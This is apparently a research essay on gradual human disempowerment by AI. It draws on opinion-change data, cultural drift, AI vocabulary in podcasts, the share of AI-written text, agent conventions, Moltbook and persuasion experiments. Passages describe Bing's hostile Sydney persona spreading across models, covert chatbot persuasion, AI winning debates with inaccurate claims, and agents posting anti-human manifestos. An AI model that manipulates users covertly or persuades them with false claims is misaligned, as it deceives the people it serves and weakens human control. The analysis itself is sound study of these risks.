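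One of the gradual-disempowerment paper's six authors replied in the comments that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die. They lose their jobs, fall out of touch and end up far from "the levers of cultural production and power", and the thesis is that the same will happen to almost everyone. The author added that mass immigration also changes culture radically, and that people who spend more and more time with AIs will go through something equivalent.

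The point about old age is weaker than it looks. Moyn (2026), in *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’*, argues that older Americans control much of the country's power and wealth. People who stop setting fashions at fifty may still own houses, chair committees and vote at seventy-five. The comparison with immigration is better, but immigrants shift a country's average opinion partly by joining the population. AIs do not vote or answer surveys, so they could shift it only by changing the minds of people who live there.

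The dispute therefore depends on whether, and how quickly, living adults change their minds about things that matter to them. American opinion on same-sex marriage is a good test because pollsters have tracked it for three decades and it has changed a lot.

### How fast generations alone can change opinion

A population's views can change through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with other views come of age, or through within-person change, as living people change their minds. Only cohort replacement has a speed limit set by the length of human life:

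yearly change = share of adults replaced × gap between newcomers and those they replace

Adult life lasts about sixty years, so roughly one adult in sixty is replaced by a newcomer each year. If newcomers are 30 points more favourable to something than the people they replace, support rises by 30 ÷ 60, or half a point, a year, which is about 15 points in a generation of thirty years. The same calculation quantifies Davidson's remark about long lives. If adult life lasted 120 years, the same gap would raise support by only a quarter of a point a year.

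The assumed gap of 30 points is about right. In May 2026, Gallup (2026) found 78 percent support for same-sex marriage among adults under 35 and 52 percent among those aged 55 and over, a gap of 26 points. Pew Research Center polling from 2013, reported by The Society Pages, found 70 percent support among Millennials (born after 1980) and 31 percent among the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945), a gap of 39 points. These gaps give yearly changes of 0.43 and 0.65 points.

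Opinion moved more than three times as fast as in the example. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. At half a point a year, it would have reached only 40 percent by 2022.

Even the largest possible gap between generations would not explain the whole rise in support. If everyone who died between 1996 and 2022 had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age had supported it, replacement would have added one sixtieth of the adult population to its supporters each year, or about 43 points in all. In fact, some young adults opposed it and many of the people who died supported it, so a great many living Americans must have changed their minds, or at least their survey answers.

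Polls by generation show that some older Americans changed their minds. Support for same-sex marriage in the Silent Generation rose from 17 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2013, when its youngest members were nearing seventy. When Pew asked people why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more.

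### Splitting the change in two

Sociologists have a standard method for estimating how much each process contributes. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied it to 39,772 answers to the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since the early 1970s. The survey did not ask about marriage until the late 1980s, so they measured the share who called sexual relations between adults of the same sex "not wrong at all". That share rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018.

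The method fits a straight-line relationship between acceptance and two things: the year of the survey and the year the respondent was born. Multiplying the survey-year slope by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the birth-year slope by the change in the average birth year gives the contribution of replacement. Dividing Kranjac and Wagmiller's totals by the number of years in each period gives these rates, in percentage points a year:

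| Period | Cohort replacement | Change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +0.27 | −0.26 |
| 1991–2002 | +0.45 | +0.87 |
| 2002–2018 | +0.51 | +1.31 |

Generational replacement had been raising acceptance since the 1970s, but until 1991 existing adults were becoming less accepting at about the same rate, so opinion looked static. The sharp rise came when existing adults began to become more accepting too. After 2002, change within cohorts contributed 21 points and replacement contributed 8, almost exactly the half-point a year in the example.

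Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a 2011 study by the sociologist Dawn Baunach, which also found that change within cohorts contributed more to the trend in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006 than the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults, likewise attributes the rise mainly to changes that affected people of all ages.

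The survey interviews different people each time, so a cohort's average can change without anyone changing their mind, as some members die and immigrants join. Deaths and immigration are unlikely to explain a change of 21 points in 16 years. It is harder to rule out that some people kept their old opinion and learned to give a more respectable answer, though for most political purposes a view that people no longer voice has already lost much of its influence.

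Attitudes can also reverse. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2026, and among Republicans it has fallen from 55 to 37 percent since 2022. Young adults still support it more than older ones do, so generational replacement must still be pushing support up, and the decline must come from people who were already adults. Gallup notes that the decline coincided with a campaign by conservative leaders against diversity programmes. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, and part of the drop among Republicans may come from supporters who stopped calling themselves Republicans. But overall support has fallen in three polls in a row, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

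Growing support for same-sex marriage may partly reflect a change in views about policy rather than in deep values. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how public debate moved from religion and morality to civil rights, which allowed people to apply a belief in equal treatment that they already held. But moral views changed too. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then dropped seven points in a single year. If people can reach new conclusions from old values, that is also a reason for concern about AI. People who value fairness or kindness might extend both to AI systems, and later give those systems a share of power, without feeling that they had given anything up.

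### Most attitudes hardly move

Same-sex marriage is an unusual case, however. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld measured how unusual by comparing opinion on it with every other attitude in two long-running American surveys. He started from a finding by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro that average opinion on most questions stayed stable between 1935 and 1990.

The best evidence for the generational view comes from panels, surveys that interview the same people more than once. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyses 183 questions and scales on attitudes and behaviour from three panels of the General Social Survey, run between 2006 and 2014. People in each panel gave three interviews over four years.

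People often give a different answer the second time. Kiley and Vaisey wanted to know whether they had really changed their minds or had a settled view from which they strayed on the day. The third interview helps to separate the two. If changes last, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people drift back to a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. In symbols,

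expected third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where b measures how predictable people are overall. A φ of 0.5 means that no lasting change is visible, and a φ close to 1 means that changes tend to last. For most questions φ came out between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all these switches had been slips or passing moods, about half of the switchers (129) would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change, even though this question scored higher than three-quarters of the others.

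Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 percent of the items. On most items, fewer than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years, and on no item did more than 5 percent. Many views on gender, race, abortion and civil liberties appeared to have set by the age of 18. Whether people thought of themselves as liberal or conservative could still change in their twenties, but showed no sign of changing after 30. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) used a different statistical method and treated each question in each panel as a separate case. A model of settled views fitted better in 71 percent of the 536 cases and a model of lasting change in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that this places significant limits on how fast culture is likely to change.

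The exceptions are more useful for thinking about AI than the average. All six questions on gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the enormous publicity the subject received and to the many leading politicians, including President Obama, who changed their position during those years. Support for legal marijuana rose similarly in the polls, but with much less sign that individuals were changing their minds, so they attribute that rise mainly to cohort replacement.

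Lasting change was also more common where something external, such as friendships or possessions, sustained it. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Using an AI system every day looks more like these behaviors than like an opinion about abortion, so people could develop a lasting dependence on AI well before their stated views about it change.

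### Why the two bodies of evidence can both be right

Panel surveys can find that hardly anyone changes their view between interviews even while polls show a large shift in national opinion. After 2002, acceptance of same-sex relations rose by about 1.3 points a year within cohorts, a net shift of 2.6 percent of adults in two years. That was one of the fastest moral shifts American pollsters have recorded, yet it would leave more than nine in ten people with the same view from one interview to the next.

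If 1 percent of adults made a lasting change every two years and all of them moved the same way, opinion would move by half a point a year, as much as generational replacement produces with a 30-point gap between generations. Usually people move in different directions and the changes cancel out. A signal that pushes everyone the same way, such as party leaders changing their position, can therefore matter a great deal even if it persuades few people in any one year.

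The panel method also misses a kind of change that matters for testing the gradual-disempowerment thesis. If everybody moved along a scale by the same amount, the shift would show up in the constant a and leave φ unchanged. Careless or misunderstood answers also pull φ towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are. Because four years is a short time in which to observe change, Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies. Lersch found that lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, but there was strong evidence that adults keep changing as they move through life.

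This evidence suggests that culture usually changes as new generations replace older ones, though rapid change does sometimes happen. Kiley and Vaisey add that public attention is scarce, so only a few beliefs can change quickly at any one time. That is reassuring if AI must overturn a whole culture before people lose control, but less so if one belief is enough, such as the belief that AI systems make better decisions than officials and should be left to make them.

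### Cultures that no longer fail

A society can adopt new values faster than it discovers that they were a mistake. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that such discovery has almost stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares culture to a car. A driver with slow reactions can stay on a straight road at low speed, but not if the road starts to twist while the car speeds up.

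In his account, natural selection used to keep harmful customs from lasting. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely separate from one another and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease were frequent, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that picked up a damaging custom. Conditions also changed slowly, so a custom that worked for the grandparents usually worked for the grandchildren.

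Hanson argues that all of this has since reversed. The world economy now doubles in under twenty years. Activists win admiration for changing norms, and their reasons are mostly unrelated to whether a group will survive. The peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into a single global one, which leaves little variety to select from. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. He exempts technology and business methods, which individual firms can vary and test, but worries about norms that nobody can change alone, such as when to marry or how many children to have.

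The main remaining correction comes from some groups having more children than others. Hanson points to the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose numbers double about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would need ten doublings, or two centuries, to reach 400 million.

A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* objects that a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years, and that the Amish may change as they multiply, perhaps by rediscovering liberal values. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast of an Amish future, but it does not make the correction faster. If growing groups also drift, the correction may never happen.

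Hanson's idea of a mistake is more troublesome, because he calls behavior "maladaptive" when lineages that practice it tend to dwindle. He lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, among the likely results of drift, and most people would count these as gains. The selection he describes worked through famine and conquest, and the ways of life that survived were not necessarily ones people enjoyed. The gradual-disempowerment thesis depends only on the narrower point that Davidson praised, that cultures had to keep their people productive.

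### Fast adoption, slow correction

Support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of Americans to a majority in fifteen years. Selection removes harmful values through the failure of whole groups, which takes generations at best and, on Hanson's account, centuries. A society could therefore adopt a harmful value much faster than selection could remove it.

This asymmetry weakens one part of the gradual-disempowerment thesis. That old constraint on culture works so slowly that losing it would do little damage within the 5 to 30 years in which AI might displace most workers. If Hanson is right, it had largely stopped working long before chatbots existed. Any serious cultural harm in that period would have to come from living people changing their minds or habits, so experiments in which AI changes opinions are more relevant than the fate of isolated sects.

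Living people can also correct mistakes quickly. Davidson expects people exploited by AI to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. This doesn't require anyone to die or any group to fail. But it depends on the harm being visible, and Overcoming Bias warns that the harms of a change in values may take a while to show. Parents would notice within months if a chatbot kept their son up every night, but if a country stopped training people to check what AI tells its officials, it might not notice the harm for twenty years.

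Hanson accepts that AI could restore selection among cultures if AI systems were free to develop cultures independently of human ones. That selection might be quick, but it would favour whatever kept the AI systems running, whether or not it was good for people.

The same-sex marriage figures also give a rough idea of how far culture could lag behind the economy. At 1.7 points a year, opinion would move by less than 9 points in five years and by about 50 in thirty. If AI displaced most workers at the fastest plausible pace, most people would still hold roughly their current values when the displacement ended. In his comments on the paper, Duvenaud concedes that the scenario assumes a sustained period of joblessness, and that an argument that things will move faster would be a good objection to it. At the slow end of the range, values would have time to change completely while most of today's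 adults were still alive.

Public resistance to handing decisions to AI could weaken even in the five-year case. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points in four years, about 4.5 points a year, while conservative leaders were pushing against it. If leaders of every party came to favour giving AI more decisions, resistance could fall at the same pace, by more than 20 points in five years.

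## AI wording in human speech, and conventions formed among AI agents

American opinion on same-sex marriage shifted when people still wrote nearly everything anyone read. If AI systems write much of what people read, values might change faster than polls on that shift suggest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change which ideas win and to speed up the competition between them.

### Why culture might speed up

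Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of variants, such as recipes, rituals and beliefs, that spread when people copy them. Once AI systems also create, spread and select variants, the ones that machines can easily understand and transmit gain an advantage, which would change the direction in which culture develops.

Cultural change could also speed up even if every variant still had to please people. A campaign team that used to draft five slogans in a week can have an AI model draft five thousand, then test them on small audiences online and keep the winner. Kulveit and colleagues think such searches could produce more addictive entertainment and more compelling conspiracy theories. The results could also displace customs that took centuries to develop. People would have less time to acquire "cultural antibodies", such as the wariness many have learned towards spam email.

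The claim that AI produces more variants is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Faster selection is less certain, because somebody has to read the five thousand slogans and people have no more time to read than before. That limit would matter less if AI systems stood in for the test audience or became a large part of the real one.

The paper's example of a variant that suits machines is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, takes on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality therefore passed from one company's product to another's in about a year and a half, without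 either company planning it.

Language models can imitate Sydney, as they can Sherlock Holmes, because their training data includes text about the character. At the crucial stage, it was people who spread Sydney, because they found it funny or alarming enough to share. AI companies responded fairly quickly, and they now usually adjust their products to stop the character from emerging.

### "Delve" in podcasts

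Writing is weak evidence of AI's effect on people's vocabulary, because authors can paste in words they never use themselves. This is much harder to do in unscripted speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in conversations for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They have since enlarged the study, which now covers 824,634 English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026, about 737,000 hours of talk. They excluded monologues and used software trained on human ratings to filter out dialogue that sounded scripted.

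To find out which words ChatGPT uses unusually often, researchers had several GPT models edit some 50,000 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, emails and school essays, and compared the wording before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored high.

Word use changes over time anyway, so a rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would prove little by itself. For each word, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before the release. They chose words for which ChatGPT has almost no preference and left out close synonyms, which it might also have affected. The mix predicts how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and how often people actually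 said it.

In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than predicted (uncertainty range 22 to 63 percent) between December 2023 and May 2024, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The gap was just over 30 percent in business and education podcasts and 9 percent in a sample covering all topics, while sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common than predicted, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13. The team also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date and found no comparable rise after any of them.

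An experiment with 496 people suggests how AI wording enters human speech. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people pick up an AI's wording without meaning to, but it can't show whether the habit lasted until the next day.

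Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 percent below the prediction in science and technology podcasts. By then "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less, so either could explain the fall. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed elevated. This difference fits the idea that people resist an influence once they can recognise it, though a handful of words is too little evidence to establish that.

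Eighteen months is very fast compared with a generation, but words are about the easiest part of a culture to change. A podcast host can start saying "delve" instead of "explore" without changing what she believes, whom she trusts or how she will vote.

### How much text AI now writes

The share of published text written with AI has grown even faster, though the figures vary enormously with what researchers count. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated it from changes in vocabulary. They extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain it if nobody used AI. If the predicted share is p and the actual share is q, then

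share of papers written with AI ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

If the earlier trend had continued, the word "these" would have appeared in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025. It appeared in 50 percent, so AI must have been used on at least 25 percent of them (0.17 ÷ 0.67). Larger sets of words typical of AI writing give a tighter estimate. For full papers, that estimate rises from 19 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2024 and 89 percent by December 2025.

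The method assumes that scientists' own vocabulary would have stayed on trend, and the podcast study is a reason to doubt that. Some of the extra words may come from people who have picked up the style and now write that way without the software. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct editing. In surveys, most researchers say they use AI to write, which supports this expectation.

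Astronomy has moved almost as quickly. According to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), the share of papers with traces of AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. That figure includes papers where a model only checked the grammar of a single section, and people still made the observations and interpreted the data.

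*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. Detection software classified about 9 percent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. Opinion pieces in three leading papers were 6.4 times as likely as news articles in the same papers to contain AI-generated text. This is worth watching because newspapers argue openly about values in their opinion pieces.

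*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of all web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. Among English-only pages, the share was 33 percent. The overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with less than 5 a year in the two years before. If the recent rate continued, half of all pages would contain such text by late 2029.

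The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July. Both teams used the same detection software, so the difference probably comes mostly from how strong a sign each required and from Visokay and colleagues' correction for the detector's errors. Pew's figure is over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release, and older pages lower the overall share.

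A count of pages also gives every page equal weight, however many people read it. AI text is least common on the most central sites, those with the most links from other important sites. Its share was about 12 percent on those sites, compared with 27 percent on the least central ones, and about 6 percent on American government and university sites. The average page people read may therefore contain less AI text than the average page online.

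There are some early signs that AI is changing what websites say as well as who writes them. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35 percent of new English-language websites as written or assisted by AI by mid-2025. These sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive tone. But the similarity scores were low in both groups (0.07 and 0.05, where 1 means identical). Dolezal and colleagues also found no reliable sign that factual accuracy or variety of style had fallen as AI text spread.

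These figures measure the spread of AI use, the first of the three clocks, and in parts of science AI use has gone nearly as far as it can in three years. They are weak evidence of how dispensable people have become. A falling human share also doesn't mean that people are producing less. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole would be relatively disempowered if it ended up in that position.

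### Agreement among machines

One experiment directly tests a small part of a separate question, whether culture needs people to carry it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of a language model play a naming game. In the standard version, 24 copies took part. At each step, the experimenters paired two at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

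Each player could see only its last five games. The instructions did not mention a wider group, so no player was trying to bring about general agreement. In three of the four models tested, the whole population was nevertheless using the same letter by about round 15. The fourth, an older model, took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement at a similar speed, and agreement also emerged when players chose from a list of 26 letters.

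In a version with two letters, Q and M, a player whose first choice matched its partner's almost always repeated it, and a player whose first choice didn't match almost always switched. Once one letter gets slightly ahead, players who choose it match more often, so more players adopt it until everyone uses it.

Chance only partly determined which letter won. Llama 3.1 players chose M 51 percent of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third game they chose it about 56 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. This small bias determined which letter the population tended to settle on. A developer who tested only one copy's first move would not have detected it.

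Ashery and colleagues then added players that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25 percent of the group. Among the models it ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. For one model, 2 percent meant a single such player in a group of 48. Llama 3.1 populations switched from the weaker letter to the stronger one without any such players.

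Critics replied that the models might be repeating what they had read about such games, and that reusing a word that has just worked is trivial for a model. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters point to the group-level bias and the tipping points, neither of which follows simply from reusing a successful word. That seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality. It doesn't fully answer the worry about training data, since there is a large literature on naming games, although it is hard to see what a model could have read that would make it favour M over Q.

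How long fifteen rounds take depends on how often the agents meet. If a round took four hours, a convention would form in two and a half days. The experiment gives no reason to expect values to form as quickly. Nobody loses anything if the group settles on Q, whereas acting on a value usually requires somebody to give something up. People also designed the game, set the rewards and decided when it ended.

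### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for AI agents, looked like a test without those restrictions. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to found a religion based on crustaceans, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Screenshots spread worldwide, and Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, when technological change supposedly escapes human control.

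Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, asked how much of this the agents had done unprompted. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured the irregularity of each agent's timing as

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

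An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.25. Li treated a CoV under 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a CoV over 1 as a sign of human prompting.

Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent looked autonomous and 55 percent looked human-prompted, with the rest in between. Li also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently run as a bot farm, produced almost a third of all comments. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and a flaw in the site let people post as any agent.

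These percentages count agents rather than posts, so they don't measure how much of the content people prompted. Timing is also an imperfect sign of autonomy. An unreliable server can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an agent can post on a regular schedule about a topic a person chose, for example if someone writes "preach about lobsters" into its standing instructions. Because of such instructions, 15 percent may be too high an estimate of the share of agents that acted on their own ideas.

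Even the agents that ran by themselves did not form much of a society. Li found that about 94 percent of comments replied directly to a post and almost none continued a conversation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and reached no consensus. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes agents reacting in parallel rather than sustaining an exchange. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), what looks like a culture is often a set of loosely connected posts in a common style. Agents built on similar models would probably share a style even if they learned nothing from one another.

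Agents had more reason to agree in the naming game than on Moltbook, which would explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Agents in the game lost points whenever they failed to match, while those on Moltbook lost nothing by ignoring everyone else. Conventions are therefore more likely to form where agents need to coordinate, such as when shopping agents haggle with sellers' agents, than on a site where they merely post. These conventions would at first cover prices and procedures, and people might not notice them for some time.

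Text from AI agents can still influence later models through training data, even if the agents and models never converse. In experiments for *The Moltbook Files*, training a model on Moltbook posts lowered its scores for factual accuracy and for alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. Sydney also influenced later models through training data, but that depended on journalists taking an interest in it, while the Moltbook posts needed no press coverage. Developers choose what goes into the training data, though, and could leave Moltbook out.

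### What a change in values would look like

None of these cases measures values. Experiments on persuasion can test whether control of cultural production lets anyone set people's preferences, but the podcast study suggests a way to look for the effect in whole populations. Researchers could find moral questions on which a popular model's answers differ from most people's, and check whether opinion moved towards the model's answers after its release. The result would be more convincing if the shift was largest among heavy users and changed direction when the developer changed the model.

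Such a study would need repeated interviews like those Kiley and Vaisey used. People can pick up an AI's opinions as easily as its vocabulary and drop them just as easily once they become embarrassing, so the study would also need to track actions that take money or effort, such as donations, votes or how people treat their families.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content is made by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. These measures would be more informative if they also covered whether the audience is people or other AIs. A report that an AI writes for a manager still has to be useful to the manager, but if another AI reads it and a third acts on it, the only human check left is whoever pays for the computers.

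A practice could show that a culture no longer needed human carriers only if it persisted among agents after people stopped prompting it and new agents learned it from older ones. Some of the new agents would have to be built on another company's models, because copies of one model may behave alike without learning from each other. The evidence would be stronger if the practice also survived an attempt by the agents' owners to remove it.

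Moltbook went through a crude version of this test in its first week. A security breach forced the site offline for 44 hours, and people then had to log their agents back in by hand. Agents with irregular, human-looking timing dominated the first hours after the site returned. Three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous before the shutdown did not reappear in the period Li studied.

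## Persuasion experiments: how fast AI can change what people believe

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that AI systems could write most of what people read without controlling culture, provided that people still choose what to pay for. He expects AI to dominate the supply of culture but people to dominate demand, because they will own the capital that earns nearly all income once wages disappear. An ideology in favour of human extinction would struggle to find customers, since people have strong instincts against dying and would have the money to buy something else. He also expects this wealth to be concentrated, so a few rich people might account for most of the demand.

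Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, as economists usually do. He thinks culture largely forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that often influence right-wing political debate in the United States. They are run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. He thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as the people posting.

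Davidson answered that humans will own the AIs that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that people already mass-produce clickbait. The owner of a cultural AI might be a company whose shareholders want profit, competing with others to make whatever is hardest to stop watching. Ownership looks like a weak form of control here. For example, a woman whose pension fund holds shares in a video app has no say in what it recommends to her children.

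Another commenter gave a better argument for Davidson's view. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because nobody on the aristocrats' side was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, a pro-human side that funds only 1 percent of the content might produce work as engaging as the other 99 percent. Readers could then choose the version they liked, and the volume of content on each side would matter very little.

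Kulveit's argument holds only if producers can change what people want and make the change last. Persuasion experiments test a narrow version of this, usually with opinions about a single policy.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in conditions close to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, to show how views would have changed anyway. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

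Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely their views are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The smaller effect, 0.04 standard deviations, is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between them. Adjusting for people's starting views would reduce the uncertainty, but the true effect could still plausibly be anywhere from zero to two or three times the estimate. Even at three times the estimate, it would be less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

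Velez and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that a chatbot cannot force its user into an openly persuasive conversation. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to have one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already separated persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is then roughly

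share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

If hidden arguments persuade the people who receive them as well as open ones do, the two results imply that fewer than one participant in ten received the equivalent of a full conversation. This is plausible, because someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets can easily go two months without mentioning economic policy.

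Hidden arguments might also be weaker because they have to stay unnoticed, which rules out presenting a lot of evidence. But secrecy itself seems to help the persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it at least 2 points less persuasive on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. The weak result is therefore more likely due to rare exposure.

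It may also explain a puzzle raised in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to very persuasive systems for some time, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of persuasion on that scale outside experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly expects that turning the ability into real influence will be harder than demonstrating it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of three or four points and would miss a one-point shift.

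### AI against debaters and canvassers

When people engage in a text conversation, AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers have recruited. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

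The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for another round after eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

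| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

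Most of AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Debaters averaged 54 words and about a minute and a half per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did as well as the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which partners had made things up.

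In the remaining experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by 21p. This matters because earlier work had found that AI's effect on what people think does not predict its effect on what they do. However, the sums were tiny, and the researchers had just given participants the money.

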